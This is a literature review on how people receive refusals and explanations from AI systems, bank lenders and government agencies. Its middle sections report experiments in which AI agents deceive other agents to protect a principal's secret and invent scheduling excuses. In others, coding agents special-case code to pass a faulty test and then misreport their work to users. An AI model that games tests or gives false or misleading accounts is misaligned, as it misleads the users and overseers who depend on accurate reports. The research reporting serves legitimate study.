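Interviews offer some support for the second expectation. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 people and interviewed ten mental health professionals and six users about refusals in conversations about mental health. Users preferred wording that attributed the refusal to the system's limits over wording that suggested they had done something wrong. One user felt shame when a chatbot told her she was bringing up something inappropriate, but she liked the message from Replika, a companion app, that it was "still learning how to talk about this topic".

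Citing a rule may spare users this shame, but it also reminds them that a company is behind the conversation. One interviewee called blunt refusals "corporate" and said they hurt the way institutional carelessness does. Another felt "kind of betrayed" when a chatbot wouldn't help him in an online quarrel, although he knew it was only a machine with safety protocols. He already knew what a policy-based refusal would have explained, but that knowledge hadn't made the refusal feel much better.

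The interviews also suggest that the advantage of partial compliance may not last. The woman who described feeling shame had learned to recognise the boilerplate in gentler refusals that change the subject, which she called "camouflaged". She had come to prefer blunt refusals because at least she knew what was happening. Zheng and colleagues showed each participant every type of refusal only once, so participants had no time to learn to recognise such boilerplate.

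Six users are too few to show how people in general respond, and people who turn to a chatbot in distress are unusually vulnerable to rejection. A refusal may hurt them considerably, and one man said he felt he was losing a friend.

### What developers tell models to say

Developers' rules limit which of these accounts a model may give. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should be open about declining but doesn't have to give its reasons. It also must not deliberately give a weakened answer while pretending otherwise. That seems to rule out the kind of partial compliance users liked best, at least when the model conceals that it is holding back.

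A business that builds a product on Claude can tell it to keep its instructions confidential. Claude may then decline to reveal them, but it shouldn't deceive users about them, and it should still tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, similarly allowed a model to leave out confidential information but not to lie to protect it.

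Under rules like these, users should learn that the model has refused but may not learn on whose authority. If an airline privately instructs its chatbot not to discuss compensation for delays, the chatbot can say that it isn't able to help with compensation in this chat, but it can't claim that no compensation exists or invent a regulation against discussing it. Because a fuller explanation would reveal the airline's instruction, the passenger gets something close to a bare refusal, which is the kind people like least.

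### Agents with a reason they can't give

An AI agent that has to keep private the reasons of the person it represents may invent an excuse instead. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) sets up this situation in a simulated company where AI agents divide up work on behalf of employees. Two employees, Alice and Carol, refuse to work with their colleague Bob because he has harassed them, and they have told only a few people in confidence. One of them has to join Bob's task. Their agents learn about the problem from private messages, and another agent keeps asking anyone who turns down a task for "the actual obstacle".

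A truthful agent would say it is refusing because Alice, its principal, doesn't want to work with Bob. An agent could also decline to explain, or give in and take the task. Nobody told the agents to lie. Taraz and colleagues tested seven openly available models under three levels of confidentiality instruction, with 140 agents at each level.

| Confidentiality instruction | Revealed the wish to avoid Bob | Made a false claim | Misled with true statements | Did neither while avoiding Bob |
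|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 38% | 38% |
| General | 29% | 29% | 47% | 20% |
| Strong and specific | 1% | 28% | 41% | 21% |

The instructions protected the secret but also made deception more common. Most agents that deceived used true facts to do it. For instance, they mentioned real past projects and concluded that Alice was well suited to the other task, although her messages showed that she was unprepared for it. About 30 in 100 agents made false claims whether or not the strictest instruction included "never lie on Alice's behalf".

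Only a minority kept the secret without misleading anyone, as the developers' rules seem to require. This didn't work well for getting the decision accepted. The other agents kept pressing for a reason, and most runs under the general instruction ended with nobody assigned to work with Bob.

In another version, Taraz and colleagues gave Alice's agent an excuse. A colleague asks Alice for an hour at four o'clock, and Bob then proposes his first meeting for the same hour. The agent can accept the colleague's request and tell Bob that Alice is booked. GPT-5.6 Sol used this excuse in eight of ten runs, while Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash each used it in at most two of ten. When Alice had no objection to Bob, her agent usually suggested moving the colleague's slot instead.

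In this excuse, the agent cites a real commitment and presents it as fixed, although it knows the commitment can be moved. Bisel and Kramer found that people also use company policy as an excuse. An AI agent could cite a real policy that allows exceptions as if it allowed none, and the person it refuses would have trouble telling.

These results come from one invented workplace, with a secret that most people would want an agent to protect. The rates could be quite different for a dull secret such as a price limit. The listeners were AI agents, so the experiment doesn't show how often a human colleague would believe the excuses.

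### How models account for breaking a rule

Models also make excuses for their own misconduct. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models workplace dilemmas where they could take a shortcut, such as marking a failing software test as skipped. They then looked in the models' answers for the techniques that offenders use to excuse themselves, as described by Sykes and Matza and later criminologists.

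When the models answered as themselves, they chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 dilemmas. When the prompt told them to assume human impulses such as stress and fear, they chose it in 64 of 700. The shortcut answers contained 3.2 techniques on average, while the honest answers contained almost none. Denial of responsibility appeared in 98 percent of the shortcut answers and a plea of necessity in 94 percent.

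The prompt largely explains the dramatic percentages, because a model told to play someone under stress will naturally cite the stress. The result shows that models have learned how people excuse themselves, which isn't surprising given their training data, but it doesn't show that they use such excuses in ordinary work.

In a second experiment, which was closer to ordinary work, AI agents had to write small programs to a specification and were told that the team would accept the work once it passed every test. One of the five tests contradicted the specification. In one task, it required the program to convert 100°C to 210°F instead of the correct 212°F. The agents were not allowed to change the tests, so an honest agent would have to leave one failing.

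Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts, and in 238 of them they reported the faulty test. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 percent of its attempts, usually by adding a special case to its program. Qwen3.7-Plus cheated in 69 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 percent. Ozer and Nti later added Gemini 3.6 Flash, which cheated in 100 percent of its attempts, and Kimi K3, which cheated in 69 percent.

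Some agents defended the cheating in their private reasoning by appealing to an authority. DeepSeek's agent wrote, "The tests are the source of truth since I can't modify them." This is close to "I was instructed to", and it's half true. The instructions did make passing the tests the condition for acceptance, but they also told the agent to follow the specification. The agent treated the instruction that suited the result as the one that counted. Ozer and Nti found such passages by searching the transcripts, so they are examples of the pattern and don't show how common it was.

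Once the instructions said that the specification took priority over a contradictory test, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts. Clear instructions evidently prevent both the cheating and this excuse for it. They also make it easier to judge an agent that still claims to have been following orders, because the person who gave the orders can check that claim.

In the original runs, users would often have had no explanation to judge. In their reasoning, the agents recognised the conflict in 97 percent of the 467 cases of cheating, but they explained it clearly to the user in only 30 percent. In another 22 percent, they stated or implied that the program followed the specification. In its report on the temperature task, GPT-5.6 Sol cited the tests' "explicit 100°C calibration expectation" as an authority but didn't disclose that the test was wrong.

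Unlike the other models that cheated, Kimi K3 told the user in 70 of its 83 cases that it had gone against the specification to pass the test, and asked the team to correct the test. Ozer and Nti didn't ask users what they thought of either kind of report. Kimi's is probably easier to accept, because it identifies the instruction the agent followed and the one it broke, and the user can still reverse the choice.

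## Automated refusals of credit, visas and benefits

An American bank that refuses someone a loan can't give its own policy as the only reason. Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule against discrimination in lending, requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons or tell them that they can ask for the reasons. Under the regulation's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, it is "insufficient" for a lender to cite its "internal standards or policies" or to state that the applicant didn't reach a qualifying score.

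Regulation B reflects the same concern as the research on managers' accounts, that an explanation can be true and still inadequate, but it sets a legal standard and isn't evidence about how people react to a refusal. Most experiments on automated refusals test the effects of the explanation and of having an AI make the decision, and don't include any appeal to authority.

### What lenders have to disclose

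A lender's stated reasons must accurately describe the factors it used. If a bank automatically rejects anyone who has been bankrupt, it must name the bankruptcy, though its AI can also mention the policy. The bank must not cite a factor that played no part in the decision, but a refused applicant would have trouble telling if it did.

Lenders don't have to disclose much more than that. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the rule, a lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short or explaining why it matters. If the same rule covered the housing agency, "income" would probably be enough. The family would know which fact to check, but not the figure the agent used or the limit it applied.

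The rule makes no exception for AI. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that use complex algorithms that an opaque model was no excuse for leaving out the reasons. In a 2023 circular, it warned lenders not to pick the nearest reason on a sample form if it wasn't the real one. The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Because the circulars only interpreted the regulation, lenders still have to give specific reasons, but they have less official guidance on how to do so when they use AI. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) has published advice on how lawyers can keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

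The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, and GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) gives 21 July as the effective date. The CFPB's summary, *12 CFR Part 1002*, mentions no change to refusal notices. However, the amendments removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that disadvantaged a protected group. This makes some of the reasons given in notices less useful to applicants. An applicant who learns that "length of residence" counted against her, and who thinks this criterion mostly excludes immigrants, can no longer use that test to challenge it.

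Two groups, including the National Urban League, sued over the amendments on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Some states are moving in the other direction. From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that an AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*).

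### The European right to an explanation

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act covers a wider range of decisions. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, people can ask these organisations for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the AI is on the Act's list of high-risk systems, which includes many systems for assessing creditworthiness, eligibility for public benefits and visa applications.

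Unlike Regulation B, Article 86 requires an explanation of what the AI did, but it doesn't specify which reasons are insufficient. If an agency answered "the AI applied our policy", it would describe the AI's role only minimally. A court would probably not find this clear and meaningful, because it leaves out what the policy was and how it applied.

The right has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, but it probably has little practical effect yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Until then, it is hard to see which systems the right could cover. Systems already in use by that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. People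 dealing with a benefits agency that keeps its old software could therefore wait nearly four years to use the right.

Europeans already have a related right under data protection law. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused someone a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court decided that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used their personal data, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. It suggested that a company could explain how different data would have changed the result.

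### How people judge an explained refusal

Reuben Binns and colleagues (2018) had already tested that kind of explanation in *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"*. They compared four styles, which might read like this for a refused loan:

- Input influence: "Your income counted strongly against you, and your payment history slightly in your favour."
- Sensitivity: "You would have received the loan if your income had been £3,000 higher."
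- Case-based: "The past customer most similar to you failed to repay."
- Demographic: "Of customers in your age group, 40 percent failed to repay."

Binns and colleagues ran a laboratory study with 19 people and two online experiments with 325 and 65 people. The situations included loans, insurance and promotions at work. In the larger experiment, each participant saw only one style of explanation, and the style made no clear difference to how just the decision seemed. The situation mattered more. In the smaller experiment, participants saw several styles and thought case-based explanations less just than others.

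Someone refused a loan gets one letter and can't compare it with three alternatives. An experiment that shows everyone both "our policy requires this" and a detailed explanation may therefore exaggerate how much the difference matters to real applicants. But the larger experiment doesn't show that applicants wouldn't care about the difference, because all four of its styles contained some information about the decision.

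Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested the effect of explaining a decision separately from the effect of letting people challenge it. Their 267 participants read about an algorithm that decided on loans. An explanation made people feel better informed, while a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Having a human oversee the algorithm had no detectable effect on either. If the same is true of the housing agency, a good explanation can't fully make up for having no appeal.

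In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2022), Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman also found that a chance to appeal made decisions with bad outcomes seem more legitimate. Participants read short descriptions of companies' algorithmic decisions, which varied in importance, outcome, safeguards and the data the algorithm used. They considered decisions with good outcomes more legitimate. Notices and impact statements generally didn't help. Most of the benefit of an appeal disappeared when the algorithm had relied on something arbitrary or morally dubious, such as the day of the week or the person's race.

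An honest explanation can therefore make a decision less acceptable by revealing a bad reason for it. A company with an embarrassing criterion then has a motive to cite its policy without naming the criterion. Regulation B forbids lenders to do this.

In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) studied two government decisions, a denied visa application, where officials have little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have a good deal. He varied whether outsiders could inspect the algorithm and whether the person received an explanation of the result. The explanation increased trust more than access to the algorithm did, and some of the added trust extended to the human official. But the effects differed between the scenarios, so a finding about visas may not hold for benefits. Citing the rules might be more convincing where they largely settle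 the case than where someone has to decide whether a claimant looks suspicious.

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, object to treating public acceptance as the measure of legitimacy. In their view, legitimacy depends mainly on whether the decision-maker is entitled to decide, and people can be wrong about that because they are used to an automated system, assume it is objective, or cannot see how it works. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that studying public opinion is useful, partly because it can put pressure on institutions to change.

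They also point out that outside suppliers often make substantive policy choices without authorisation when they build these systems. Suppose a supplier chose the score above which a benefits agency's AI treats a claim as suspicious. If the AI then cites "agency policy", claimants may well believe it, but the agency may never have considered that score. The statement would make the decision seem more legitimate by misidentifying who made it.

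### Whether a reason needs content

People may not examine the reason closely enough to notice such problems. Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) propose in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* that people often judge an algorithm's fairness by superficial cues, and think harder when they have the motivation and capacity. They haven't yet tested this early framework.

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) is the classic evidence for this idea. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier and asked to go first. The experimenter gave some people a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), some an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), and some no reason. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large otherwise. The table shows how many people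 agreed.

| Reason given | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Empty | 93% | 24% |
| Real | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was large. By analogy, "our policy doesn't allow it" might satisfy someone refused a late hotel checkout but not someone who has lost a housing payment. This fits Bies and Shapiro's suggestion that people consider explanations more carefully when an outcome is bad for them.

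The experiment is a rather distant analogy, however. Each small-favour group had only about 15 people, so the empty reason's advantage over giving no reason amounts to five people. Participants were also deciding whether to do a stranger a favour, while a refused applicant has no choice about the refusal. An appeal to policy also isn't quite as empty as "I have to make copies", because it suggests equal treatment.

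Valerie Folkes (1985) partly repeated the photocopier experiment and found that people did pay attention to the reason, even for small favours. They were more willing to help when the reason was something the other person couldn't control. A decision-maker who cites policy similarly claims not to control the outcome, so the claim may have some effect of its own, at least when people believe it.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) tested empty, or "placebic", explanations from an algorithm. Thirty people tried a prototype that gave nutrition recommendations with a real explanation, a placebic one or none. They trusted it about as much with placebic explanations as with real ones. Each group had only about ten people, so the experiment could have missed quite a large difference. A bad food recommendation is also easy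 to ignore, so at best the result shows that empty explanations can win trust when little is at stake.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) ran a somewhat larger experiment, reported in *My, my, how can I resist you?*. They asked 80 people to guess whether ten old Eurovision songs had finished first or last in the contest. Participants then saw an AI's predictions, which were right only half the time, and could change their answers. The AI also gave half of the participants explanations that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of each song's lyrics. These explanations sounded plausible but had nothing to do with how the AI made its predictions.

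People who received these bogus explanations were less likely to follow the AI's suggestions and more critical of its performance, yet they reported trusting it more. An explanation may make an AI seem more trustworthy in general while giving people something specific to disagree with. But only 31 people completed the main trust questionnaire. The group with explanations had also spent longer on its first guesses and got more of them right (70 percent compared with 63 percent) before seeing anything from the AI, so its members may have been more careful. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about using trust ratings to measure acceptance.

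### Convincing reasons that are false

Reasons with more content can mislead people more than empty ones. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated how true 20 statements were, saw feedback from an AI, and could then revise their ratings. Some participants rated news headlines and others rated trivia. Some saw only the AI's classification of each statement as true or false, while others also read its explanation. Each participant received both honest and deceptive feedback.

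Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than false classifications alone or honest explanations did. The comparison with honest explanations may be slightly unfair, because they often confirm what someone already thinks and so leave less to change. Participants who scored well on cognitive reflection, the habit of checking a first intuition, weren't necessarily better protected against deceptive explanations.

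They did find explanations less credible when the reasoning was logically invalid. In the housing example, a family could notice the error if the agent told them that their income of $2,700 was above a limit of $2,900. But if the agent gave the limit as $2,900 when it was really $3,200, the message would make sense, and the family would have to look up the rule to find the mistake. The invented login policy at Cursor was convincing in the same way.

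Danry's participants had no personal stake in most of these statements, so they had less reason to be suspicious than someone who has lost a payment. But people tend to already know something about news and trivia, while few benefit claimants know the income rules in detail.

An AI's reasons can also influence the officials meant to catch its mistakes. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, Jacqueline Lane, Léonard Boussioux and colleagues describe a field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs challenges for social innovators. The 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 entries to a global health challenge. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some saw both the recommendation and the AI's written rationale.

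Evaluators with either kind of AI help made better decisions than those without it, judged against later in-depth reviews by experts. The written rationales led evaluators to follow the AI more often but didn't improve their decisions further. The AI influenced them most when it recommended rejection, and the rationales made them more likely to accept mistaken rejections. The evaluators were working quickly through many entries, which probably tempted them to accept a fluent argument. Caseworkers with a large backlog may be in a similar position.

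These evaluators weren't the people being refused, so the experiment isn't evidence about whether applicants accept a rejection. It is relevant to appeals, though. If the family appeals and the caseworker reviewing the decision reads the AI's reasons first, the caseworker may be less likely to correct the decision, even though the family found those reasons unconvincing.

### A rule to appeal against

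Citing a policy therefore risks making people accept a decision more readily without making them any better able to check it. An agency could benefit from this without intending to deceive anyone. Suppose it adds "as required by agency rules" to its notices and appeals fall from 100 a month to 80. The agency could not tell from the fall alone whether the 20 missing appeals would have come from families with no case, who now understand that it treats everyone alike, or from families with good grounds who decided that arguing with a rule was pointless.

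Citing a rule can give people something to appeal against when the notice identifies the rule. If the agent writes that rule 12 ends payments to a family of four with a monthly income above $2,900, the family can check whether the rule exists, whether it covers them and whether it counts back wages as income. A general reference to "our policies" gives them nothing similar to check, which is presumably why Regulation B does not accept it as an answer.

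Even a precise citation helps little without the figures, since the family might not realise that the agent had counted back wages as ordinary pay. Colorado's law is stronger than Regulation B here because customers will see the data as well as the reason. An explanation that includes the data is also harder to fake, since people usually know more about their own income than about an agency's rules.

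People then need someone who will reconsider the decision. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that an agency must give welfare recipients adequate notice and a hearing before it stops their payments. The timing matters because a family whose payments stopped first would have to find the rent some other way while it waited for a hearing.

An appeal process can create the same problem as a cited policy. In Martin and Waldman's study, offering an appeal made bad outcomes seem more legitimate, although participants only read about the appeal and never learned whether it worked. An agency might gain legitimacy from an appeal that almost nobody wins, particularly if its reviewers defer to the AI's written reasons. As a partial remedy, reviewers could read the family's records and reach a view before seeing what the AI wrote.

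The case for citing rules is strongest when the agent gives the rule, the figures and a way to challenge them. A family that really was over the limit would then have less reason to spend an evening on an appeal.
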